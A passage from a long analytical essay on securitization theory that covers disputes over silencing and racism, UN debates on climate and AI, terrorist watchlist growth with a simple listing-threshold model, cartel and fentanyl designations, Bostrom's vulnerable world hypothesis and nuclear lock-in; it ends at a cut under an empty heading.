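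If the hospital forbids its staff to talk to outsiders, the nurse never gives her warning. Bertrand calls this locutionary silencing. In illocutionary disablement, the nurse addresses parliament, but her words don't count as a warning because the members assume that a nurse who talks about danger is asking for better pay. In illocutionary frustration, the members understand that she is declaring a threat to the nation, but they refuse to accept it.

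A hotline would help the nurse only against the hospital's ban. If the members take her for a union negotiator, she needs a different audience, or these members need to change how they listen to her.

It is less clear that a refusal silences anyone. In Wæver's version of the theory, a securitizing move needs the audience's agreement, so people with bad arguments fail too. Parliament doesn't silence a man by voting down his baseless warning of an invasion. But its members have wronged the nurse if they would have accepted the same evidence from a minister. The Copenhagen School lists the speaker's authority among the conditions that help a move succeed, which accurately describes how she loses but leaves open whether she should.

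Bertrand also argues that marginalized people can't securitize because others are already speaking for them or treating them as the threat. She illustrates this with the assaults on women in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which had led to 1,054 criminal complaints by the following February. German politicians soon turned the attacks into an argument about migration, presenting a danger to women as a danger to Germany from refugees, some of whom were women. Within weeks, parliament made it easier to deport foreigners who commit crimes.

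She includes well-meaning academics among those who speak for others. Taken strictly, this would leave an outsider who learned of honor killings no decent option, since silence doesn't help the women either. But Pakistani lawyers were already speaking publicly about the killings in 1999, at considerable risk, and an outsider could at least begin by repeating what they said.

### The charge of racism

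Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2019) made a much harsher criticism in *Is securitization theory racist?*, arguing that racist thought is part of the theory's foundations. On their reading, the theory defines "normal politics" as reasoned, civilized dialogue and treats securitization as a possible slide back into an uncivilized state of nature. It places civilization in Europe, leaving out Europe's colonial violence, and places "primal anarchy" especially in Africa. They argue that it therefore puts order ahead of justice and makes becoming like Europe a moral duty.

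The founders, Wæver and Buzan, replied at length in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility* (2020). They say that the three longest quotations in the article misrepresent them. Two come from a passage in the 1998 book that sets out a traditionalist's position, which the book then rejects. The third is by another scholar, Marina Sbisà, whose words Wæver had used as an epigraph to an article.

They also deny that the theory describes what normal politics is like. According to the 1998 book, every society has rules, including those where secrecy or rights violations are routine, and securitization takes an issue out of whatever was normal there. In their work on religion, the alternative to securitizing a faith is practicing it, which has little to do with reasoned dialogue. They had described Europe as so violent that its leaders came to treat the continent's own past as the threat and used that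 threat to justify European integration. They say most of the African material in the charge comes from a later book that develops a different theory.

Readers can check these claims against the texts. On the evidence they present, Wæver and Buzan have the stronger case, particularly on "normal politics", where the 1998 wording is explicit. They grant that the phrase invites the misreading and that some pages could start a discussion about "civilizationism". As they acknowledge, an author's account of a text isn't final, because the text can depend on assumptions that its author would reject.

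Another part of the charge doesn't depend on any quotation. Under apartheid, the South African police arrested hundreds of thousands of Black people a year for breaking the pass laws, which controlled where they could live and work. Officers made these arrests every working day under statutes, with no new declaration of emergency. If normal politics means whatever people in a given place treat as normal, these arrests were normal politics, and a scholar looking for exceptions would have no reason to examine them. With that definition, the theory doesn't favor Europe, but scholars using it can easily overlook routine racial violence.

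Wæver and Buzan distinguish between what a theory doesn't do and what it can't do, and they list studies that have used their theory to analyze racism. A researcher could trace South Africa's pass laws back to old claims that white rule was in danger, provided somebody once made such a claim. Where officials built up the practice bit by bit, the researcher would do better with the Paris School's attention to routine. Securitization theory can miss such cases, so finding no securitization doesn't prove that people are safe. This is a real gap, but it doesn't show that the theory has racist foundations.

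The charge about order and justice is also a partly valid objection to Wæver's preference for desecuritization. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend a high school that a mob and the governor had kept them out of. The danger to those students came from ordinary local politics. The founders' position allows for such cases, since they prefer desecuritization only in the abstract and accept that securitization may be better in a particular situation.

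Howell and Richter-Montpetit had also accused Lene Hansen's mermaid article of an "Orientalist imaginary", and Hansen (2020) replied in *Are ‘core’ feminist critiques of securitization theory racist?* Coleman (2021), in *Racism! What do you mean?*, argues that both sides underestimated how deeply colonialism and racism run in the foundations of security studies. Jarrod Hayes, in *It isn’t just about Wæver and Buzan* (Duck of Minerva, 2020), agrees that the theory needs this kind of scrutiny but thinks the verdict that it is beyond saving is unsupported. He worried that doctoral students who used the theory, including ethnic minority scholars studying race, might struggle to publish their work.

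Several parties to the dispute over who gets silenced soon complained of silencing themselves. The founders wrote that the journal ought to retract the article. Richter-Montpetit's department at the University of Sussex issued a statement opposing personal attacks on her and Howell and pressure on journals to retract work on race. Wæver told Copenhagen's University Post that he had "never felt so bad" about his career. A student deciding whether to use the word "securitization" could reasonably fear both camps, because the field is so small.

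### Small islands at the Security Council

In April 2007 Britain brought climate change before the United Nations Security Council for the first time. Papua New Guinea, speaking for Pacific island states, said that the changing climate threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large countries. This was clearly a declaration of threat, but Pakistan, speaking for a large group of developing countries, answered that the Council was the wrong place to discuss climate change, and China agreed.

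The islands tried again in 2009, when they got the General Assembly to pass a resolution, by consensus, on the "possible security implications" of climate change. In 2011 Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, asked the Security Council for a special representative on climate and security and for a study of whether the United Nations could cope with the effects of climate change. The Council replied with a statement that climate change might, "in the long run", aggravate existing threats to peace, but it didn't create the post. In 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. It had 113 co-sponsors and won twelve of the fifteen votes, but Russia vetoed it.

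In Roe's terms, most of the world accepted the identification of the threat, but the Council refused the mobilization. Hansen's idea of subsumption also fits. The Council has been most willing to discuss the climate where drought might contribute to a war, as around Lake Chad, because its job is to deal with armed conflict. Tuvalu could lose most of its land without any armed conflict. By 2021 the islands' claim that they might cease to exist had become a proposal about the causes of civil wars on other continents.

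Small island states did better elsewhere. The 2015 Paris Agreement commits governments to pursue efforts to hold warming to 1.5°C, a limit the islands had demanded for years while larger countries talked of two degrees. In 1991 an island coalition asked for a scheme to compensate countries for damage from rising seas, and in 2022 governments agreed to set up a fund. Vanuatu also persuaded the UN General Assembly to request an opinion from the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 the court called climate change an "urgent and existential threat" and found that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate.

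The islands won all of this through conferences and a court, which supports Wæver's view that environmental problems belong in environmental politics. But that support is weaker than it looks, because much of what they won was wording. The fund is small compared with the damage, the court's opinion is advisory, and global emissions were still rising in 2024.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

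The states behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made their securitizing move on behalf of everyone. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort after three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on how nuclear explosions affect people. The treaty's preamble says that the consequences of using these weapons "pose grave implications for human survival". On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

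None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they would never join the treaty, which they said disregarded "the realities of the international security environment". The treaty came into force in January 2021, and more than seventy states had joined by 2025, none of them nuclear-armed.

Well over half the world's governments accepted the declaration, which is about as close to a vote of humanity as anyone has come. But the measure was disarmament, and only nine governments had nuclear weapons to give up. Sears would say that the great powers are the audience that decides, and that prediction has held up. If it were also the rule for whose judgment should count, the owners of a weapon would decide whether it endangers everyone else.

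Defenders of deterrence believe that nuclear weapons prevent large wars. They reply that a state without such weapons gives up nothing by voting to ban them, so its vote may be a poor guide to what would happen after a ban. That is a reason to examine the arguments of the states that voted for a ban, and equally those of governments with arsenals to protect.

Wider participation changed what the treaty says. The treaty names the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and people harmed by nuclear tests, and it recognizes the disproportionate effect on indigenous peoples. Members must help victims on their territory and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Kiribati and Kazakhstan, where other governments once tested bombs, have led efforts to carry out these duties. The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 tests, voted for the treaty but did not join it. This was partly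 because its officials feared that the clause on victims would shift the burden from the United States to the Marshall Islands.

### Countries outside the talks on AI

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, counted the members of seven leading AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich, belonged to every one. Another 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's members and mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. These counts are weak evidence of influence, since a government can sign a declaration without changing what it says.

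The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating the scientific panel that Yoshua Bengio now co-chairs and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel is to publish an annual summary of the evidence, which should inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

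In Bertrand's terms, these bodies mainly help countries that had nowhere to speak. They may also help countries whose concerns are misunderstood. A government with no AI laboratory may worry less about superintelligence than about surveillance software that a foreign company sells to its police, and a panel drawn from many countries is more likely to recognize this as a danger. Neither body can make anyone accept the concerns raised there. The Assembly also limited both to non-military uses of AI, so a defense minister's effort to win an AI race against a rival falls outside their remit.

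Other people's decisions would still affect the 118 countries. Their hospitals could lose rented processors overnight if a laboratory carried out a pivotal act, and their universities would have to observe any limit on chips that governments agreed.

### When there is no time to ask

If a virus spreads across the world in a week, there isn't time to consult 193 governments before responding. Giving every country an equal voice can also give each one equal power to obstruct, and the country that stalls may be the one with the leaking laboratory. Proposals for wider participation in a defense system have to account for both delay and obstruction.

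But very few of the decisions in such a system have to be made in that week. Astronomers set the 1% threshold for an asteroid warning long before they found 2024 YR4, and the members of a surveillance network could likewise agree years ahead on who may close a border and who pays for the closure. Governments that don't settle these questions in advance can't plausibly claim that the emergency left them no time. The Pacific islands made their case to the Security Council in 2007, so there has been time to hear them.

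Leaving people out can also make threats harder to detect. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had some of the world's worst outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO). Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Scientists elsewhere called the decision reckless, and it did make a pandemic strain harder to spot. It also led to a framework, adopted by the WHO's members in 2011, under which companies that use the samples set aside part of their pandemic vaccines or other products for countries in need. The negotiations took four years, and during them a different influenza, H1N1, caused a pandemic in which poorer countries received vaccine late. Both sides in the argument about urgency can cite this case, though the delay would have done less harm if governments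 had negotiated the terms before Indonesia stopped sending samples.

Future generations are a harder case, because nobody can invite them. In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan (2018) treat catastrophic risk as a question of justice between generations, since people alive now take the risks and people not yet born would bear much of the loss. They compared institutions that several countries had set up to speak for future people. Bertrand's worry about speaking for others applies here, because future people can't complain that their representative has got them wrong.

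From 2001, Israel had a commissioner for future generations who could examine bills in parliament and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice let him delay legislation. Parliament didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006, and some members complained that the office had interfered too much with their work.

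## How a list of threats grows

When the US government merged its terrorist watchlists into one in December 2003, the new list held about 120,000 people. By the end of 2023 it held about 2 million, according to CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023). Officials who already run a list can add thousands of names a month without asking anybody, while Pacific island states have spent almost twenty years asking the Security Council to recognize a single danger.

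Some of this growth may reflect real danger, but the way governments build threat lists would probably make them longer even if the world became no more dangerous.

### From al-Qaeda to "associated forces"

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. Its central phrase, quoted in Grimmett's *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2006), let the president "use all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined had planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored the people who did. In practice this meant al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks, and the Taliban, who sheltered al-Qaeda in Afghanistan.

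The phrase "associated forces" does not appear in the law. Human Rights First's *Authorizing the Use of Force Against ISIS* attributes the theory behind it to the Obama administration, which wanted to fight new groups without going back to Congress. But the Bush administration had already used the phrase in 2004 to define whom it could hold at Guantánamo Bay.

Under the Obama administration's test, an associated force was an organized armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was at war with the United States or its coalition partners. A group that merely shared al-Qaeda's ideology did not qualify, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. Meehan, in *Loose Associations*, still finds the test ambiguous. If a militia fighting its own government over grazing land took in two al-Qaeda bomb makers, and one of their bombs hit a French convoy, a lawyer could argue either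 way about whether the militia had entered the fight. The test also does not require the militia to have had any part in the attacks of 2001.

The Islamic State was harder to count as an associate of al-Qaeda, which had expelled it in February 2014 and was fighting it in Syria. The administration's lawyers argued that the 2001 law covered it anyway, because it had once been al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. By then American forces had also gone after targets in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*. Savell (2021), in *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, cites a count of American "counterterrorism" operations in 85 countries between 2018 and 2020, although much of this was training and not all of it was based on the 2001 law.

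The government had a decent argument for a flexible phrase. Armed groups split, merge and rename themselves, and a law that covered only the al-Qaeda of 2001 would fail as soon as its members chose a new name. But somebody outside the government needs to check how officials apply a flexible phrase, and for years the public could not, because the list of associated forces was classified. A Pentagon spokesperson argued in 2013 that publishing the list would help the groups gain credibility. The administration did not name the groups it was fighting until December 2016, a few weeks before it left office.

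### How names reach the watchlist

The terrorist watchlist covers individuals, and far more people help compile it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024), staff at many agencies read intelligence and case files and nominate people they suspect of involvement in terrorism. Analysts at the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center check each nomination, and the Terrorist Screening Center, which manages the list, then checks that it meets minimum criteria. They all consider one file at a time, and nobody is responsible for deciding how long the list should be.

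The standard for listing someone is "reasonable suspicion", which gives officials a lot of discretion. The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014), based on leaked documents, reports that about 280,000 of the 680,000 people on the list in August 2013 had no recognized affiliation with any terrorist group. The CIA was also secretly copying data from foreign governments' databases to add to the watchlists. The United States could therefore come to suspect someone because another government already did, for its own reasons.

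| Date | People on the watchlist (approximate) |
|---|---|
| December 2003 | 120,000 |
| 2008 | 400,000 |
| November 2013 | 700,000 |
| 2017 | 1,160,000 |
| End of 2023 | 2,000,000 |

The 2013 figure comes from an official who spoke to The Intercept, and the 2008 figure from congressional testimony that doc.surf's *Terrorist Screening Database* cites. The other three are from CBS News. Larger figures are often counts of something else. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, once warned that 917,000 people were on the list, but that was a count of records, and one person can have several. Even by the more careful figures, the list gained about 58,000 people a year in its first decade and about 130,000 a year in its second.

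A failed bombing caused part of the rise. On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned American officials about him, and his name was in the intelligence database that feeds the watchlist, but nobody had moved it to the watchlist. Agencies then began submitting names more often, and the Associated Press reporter Eileen Sullivan found that the database had doubled to 1.1 million people by the end of 2013. By October 2020 it held about 2.5 million.

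An analyst who leaves the next bomber off the watchlist may have to explain herself to a Senate committee, while one who lists a harmless schoolteacher will probably never hear about it. The teacher may not find out either, because the government won't confirm whether anyone is on the list or disclose its grounds for suspicion. It has good reason for this secrecy, since a real plotter who learned he was listed would change his plans. But secrecy also hides mistakes that analysts might learn from, and it makes abuse hard to detect. Several lawsuits allege that FBI agents listed innocent people to pressure them into becoming informants.

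Officials told CBS News that some names should probably come off the watchlist, but that they don't have the staff to audit every file regularly. Russ Travers, who helped create the list, was sure that many of the people on it are dead.

Other agencies keep finding uses for the watchlist. Airport screeners, visa officers, border guards, local police and military bases all check names against the list or parts of it, and so do some foreign governments and private companies. Each new use makes a wrongful listing more harmful, because a man who once faced a longer search at the airport may now lose a job or be handcuffed at a traffic stop. The group that oversees the watchlist also runs a second one, mainly for American gangs with international ties, which lists another 40,000 people.

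### When it pays to list a suspect

A careful official with no fear of blame would still list a great many harmless people. Let *p* be the probability that someone is dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous person stays off the list, and *c* the cost of listing a harmless one. Leaving the person off has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and listing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Listing is the better choice when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which works out to

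*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

As an illustration, if *c* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, the official should list anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. The official could then list about a thousand harmless people for every dangerous one and still follow this rule. If *L* is 1,000,000, the threshold falls to about 0.0001%.

Governments do reason this way. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in late 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if this were certain.

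The rule also shows how blame affects the threshold for listing. An official may count only a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful listing, because someone else suffers it. The threshold then falls about a hundredfold, even though nobody has become more dangerous.

Very low thresholds have a further problem, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes for scientific estimates of catastrophe. When an expert calculates a tiny probability, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an analyst clears a chemistry teacher completely, but one in a thousand such analyses contains a serious error, and one in a hundred of the people cleared by mistake is dangerous. The teacher's chance of being dangerous is then at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the one-in-a-million threshold, so no investigation of that quality could keep anyone off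 the list.

The problem gets worse when a government screens a whole population. Suppose it screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a test that catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The test will flag about ten real threats and 1,000 harmless people. Each person flagged has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, so the rule with *L* at 1,000 would list all of them.

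A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would cut the 1,000 harmless people to one and still keep nearly all the real threats. But a second test takes staff, and it isn't independent if the reviewer has read the first analyst's file.

The rule also doesn't account for how each new name affects the others, so the list can become too long to use even if every listing looks sensible by itself. Park's Naval Postgraduate School thesis describes how the list's growth was straining the agencies that screen people against it. If a border post has time to question twenty travelers a day, adding people with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous will sometimes keep it from questioning someone with a one-in-ten chance.

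### Cartels and fentanyl

The quickest way to extend a list of threats is to move a familiar problem into a category that already gives the government strong powers. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump told officials to start designating drug cartels as foreign terrorist organizations. The State Department designated eight groups the next month, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, and added gangs from Haiti and Ecuador later in the year.

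A terrorist designation freezes a group's assets, bars its members from the country and makes it a crime to give the group material support. Congress created these powers in 1996 for organizations with political aims. Its definition of terrorist activity excludes some kinds of violence committed for "mere personal monetary gain", so it fits drug cartels awkwardly. The administration could answer that cartels also murder mayors and journalists to frighten governments. But the designation also affects people the cartels extort, since an avocado farmer who pays a cartel to leave his trees alone is now giving money to a terrorist organization.

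The designation did not authorize anyone to kill cartel members, but in September 2025 American forces began destroying boats that officials said were carrying drugs for such groups. By mid-December they had killed more than 80 people. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. In November it had also added to the terrorism list the "Cartel de los Soles", which it said Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, led. Venezuelans had long used the name as a nickname for officers who took drug money. In January 2026, less than two months after the listing, American forces captured Maduro, and the Justice Department's revised indictment stopped describing the cartel as an actual organization and called it a patronage system.

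Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, followed on 15 December 2025. Trump's executive order *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025) called illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and gave two milligrams as a lethal dose. Nobody had put a narcotic in this category before, according to *Trump brands fentanyl a ‘weapon of mass destruction’ in drug war escalation*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

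The comparison of fentanyl to a weapon of mass destruction has some basis. Beck (2025) notes in *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* that the order warned of a large terrorist attack with the drug. In 2002, Russian forces pumped a gas containing fentanyl derivatives into a Moscow theater to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. But almost all the deaths that made fentanyl a political issue were overdoses. By the order's measure, a kilogram contains 500,000 lethal doses, but dealers depend on their customers staying alive. The danger was also shrinking when the order was issued, since American deaths from synthetic opioids had fallen by more than a third in 2024.

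Most of the order used existing powers in new ways. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order designating fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction* (2025), it told the attorney general to pursue criminal charges and longer sentences. It also told other departments to act against financial institutions involved in the fentanyl trade. Federal law already lets the armed forces help the police in emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction, and the order asked the defense secretary and the attorney general to decide whether fentanyl justified such help. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warned that this could lead to militarized law enforcement.

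As Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* explains, the order designated both fentanyl and the core chemicals from which traffickers make it, such as piperidone. Chemists also use piperidones to make ordinary medicines. Once a list includes the ingredients of a threat, officials have grounds to watch everyone who buys them, and may watch the suppliers next.

Governments can take the same step toward earlier and earlier causes in fields far from crime. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back*, an article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, describes how the European Commission presented industrial policy as a security matter. Officials had mostly punished unfair competition after it happened, but they moved toward screening for risks in advance, with no change to the EU's treaties. This resembles Corry's riskification. The measures can be sensible, since a shortage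 of computer chips could leave hospitals without equipment. But a present threat limits what officials need to address, while almost any purchase or investment could contribute to a future one.

### A list with everyone on it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom takes this reasoning about as far as it can go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

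Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could have closed every physics department, but students would have worked out why. Once the secret spread, extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed city after city.

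Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is a much lower threshold than existential risk, so more inventions can meet it.

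Cheap mass destruction is only one way this could happen. A new weapon might give a great advantage to whichever state struck first, or billions of people might each do a little damage that added up to a disaster. A technology might also have a hidden danger. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

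Bostrom thinks that steering research and changing people's motives would help only a little. He thinks general protection would need stronger global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. Software scans the video and flags anything suspicious for an officer, who can send a drone or the police. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

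He also considers jailing anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In a footnote, he suggests a milder system in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tags.

The listing rule's threshold would fall well below 1%. A 1% threshold makes sense only if missing a plotter is 99 times as bad as jailing an innocent person, and that ratio is far too low when a city is at stake. If the city has a million people and a wrongful imprisonment counts as a tenth of a death, the threshold is one in ten million. Few people could prove they fall below it, so a list of individuals of heightened concern would tend to become a list of everybody.

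Even that might not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack whatever the penalty, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If the tags worked as well as the test in the earlier illustration, they would raise false alarms about 8 million harmless people and miss 80 attackers, who could destroy 80 cities with easy bombs. To catch those 80 as well, the operators would have to set the software to flag people on weaker evidence, which would cause many more false alarms.

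Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that he has left out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government, and that he isn't judging whether either would be good overall. He warns that a despot or an intolerant majority could take over such a system, and that even one left switched off would create "turnkey totalitarianism". He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories.

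In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp say the caveats in the article on black balls are not enough. That article appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. One was that a general defense against black balls would need worldwide real-time surveillance, in some cases before the technology exists. Cremer and Kemp argue that aspiring autocrats could easily use such advice, because greater fears justify greater powers and extinction is the greatest fear. They call governments' tendency to reassert their authority in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". Hobson and Corry similarly complain that writers on existential risk keep extending the language of security to new things, including scientific research and the spread of knowledge.

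Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that gave themselves more emergency powers had more deaths, after allowing for the size of the disaster. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a government may take more powers when a disaster is worse in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Their argument about who would run the tags is more convincing. Armies, large technology companies and powerful states are the most able to create a black ball and also the most likely to control the surveillance. Tagging every citizen does nothing about a weapons laboratory that the government owns.

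Cremer and Kemp also want societies to consider stopping dangerous technologies instead of watching everyone who might use them, and point out that a 1976 treaty seems to have ended military research on weather modification. Bostrom doesn't rule this out for particular technologies. For example, he opposes work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium. The two sides are closer here than their language suggests, and differ mainly over who decides. Cremer and Kemp would put proposals like his before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They would also set a minimum level of plausibility that a danger must reach before anyone acts on it, a limit the listing rule lacks.

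The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the danger is growing. Many people believe that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs or computers, but he has yet to see data that show such a trend for any of them. He adds that lawyers warn against making general law from extreme cases. But past data would be little comfort about a black ball, because no trend would precede the first one.

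### Dangers missing from the list

Some lists have been too short, and people died as a result. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar had attended an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia and that he held an American visa. Nobody put him on a watchlist until late August 2001. By then he was already in the United States, and on 11 September he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, had been on the watchlist until the FBI closed its investigation and took him off.

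Anyone who wants a shorter list has to account for Mateen. The FBI had investigated him and found too little to justify keeping him on the list, and that judgment may have been right on the evidence it had. A policy of removing such people will occasionally remove a killer. Keeping them all on the list would not necessarily have saved anyone in Orlando either, since being listed doesn't restrict where a person can drive.

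As a list grows, it also tends to keep missing the same kinds of threat. After the Detroit attempt, agencies sent in more names of the kind they already collected. In the early 1990s American intelligence agencies were not watching Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, while its members made nerve gas and then released it in the Tokyo subway. Another 100,000 names from the usual sources would not have helped, because the agencies weren't looking at religious sects.

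Bostrom's argument about timing is strongest here. Governments may act quickly after a city has burned, but they may never find the will to act on a danger that gives no such warning. They have known about nuclear weapons for eighty years and still haven't removed the risk of nuclear war. A surveillance system or an international agreement can take many years to set up, while somebody could turn a published laboratory result into instructions for mass killing within days.

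Rules on dangerous germs have the same weakness. Bostrom points out that they mostly control samples, although information and technology increasingly matter more. He adds that anyone facing strict rules can look for a country with looser ones. In 2018 Canadian researchers published an account of how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier. Before they built it, a list of laboratories holding the virus would not have included theirs.

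## Why first definitions last and how they are undone

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test. Four others now have nuclear weapons, but the treaty can't be amended to recognize them unless all five agree.

The terrorist watchlist grew about seventeenfold in twenty years, while this category hasn't grown at all. A definition can stay narrow and still be almost impossible to revise, even when the thing it protects shrinks. The world's nuclear arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, yet none of the five has come close to giving up all its warheads.

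### Threats that nobody has to argue for

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call securitization institutionalized, rather than ad hoc, when nobody has to argue any more that the threat exists, as with the sea behind the Dutch dikes. They thought this was most common in military affairs. A finance minister may dispute the price of a tank, but the defense ministry doesn't have to prove in each budget that foreign armies can invade.

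A settled definition saves a lot of time when the danger is real. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, and Dutch engineers would gain nothing from an annual debate on whether the sea is dangerous. But when the danger changes, nobody has a regular occasion to say so anymore. McDonald complained that securitization theory covers only the moment when somebody declares a threat. The theory is therefore better at explaining how a definition wins acceptance than why it is still in force sixty years later.

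Britain, for example, has continued to justify nuclear weapons even as the threat has changed. In July 1941, when the enemy was Germany, a secret British committee reported that no country would want to be "caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities". By the time Britain tested a bomb in 1952, the enemy was the Soviet Union. In 2006, with the Soviet Union gone, the government described its nuclear deterrent as insurance against the "uncertainties and risks of the future", a threat so vague that it can never be shown to have passed. Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, adds that the government did not fully examine the case for giving the weapons up before it began its campaign to renew them.

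### How the bomb became hard to give up

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. A city council could easily have kept cars out of the center in 1900, but it had no reason to. By 1960 it could see the traffic and smoke, but half the residents needed a car to get to work.

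Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham, applies the dilemma to nuclear weapons in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). Many leading scientists wanted international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The talks failed, and by the time most people agreed that nuclear weapons could destroy civilization, governments had organized their alliances and armed forces around them.

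Rendall's other explanation concerns who pays. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, at the price of a far worse war if deterrence ever fails. If the chance of failure is *p* each year, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *p*, the annual risk of nuclear war, is 1%. A president with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4%, and may reasonably consider that acceptable if deterrence prevents conventional wars. Over a century the risk is 63%, and over five centuries it is more than 99%. Each president can make the same calculation and leave the problem to the next one. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", because the people who start relying on it get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the expected harm. Surveys found that Americans and Russians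 thought nuclear war surprisingly likely, but earlier research suggests that they didn't expect it soon.

He had already drawn the moral conclusion in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*. If deterrence doesn't prevent wars, relying on it is foolish, and if it does, people now alive are making themselves safer at the expense of their descendants.

Rendall considers nuclear catastrophe inevitable in the long run if nothing is done, but that is true only if the risk stays well above zero. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. Defenders of deterrence could say that better communications and safer weapons are lowering the risk this way, but they would need evidence that it keeps falling. Walker sees the opposite, with arms control treaties weakening and governments again talking about fighting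 with nuclear weapons.

### Embedded weapons

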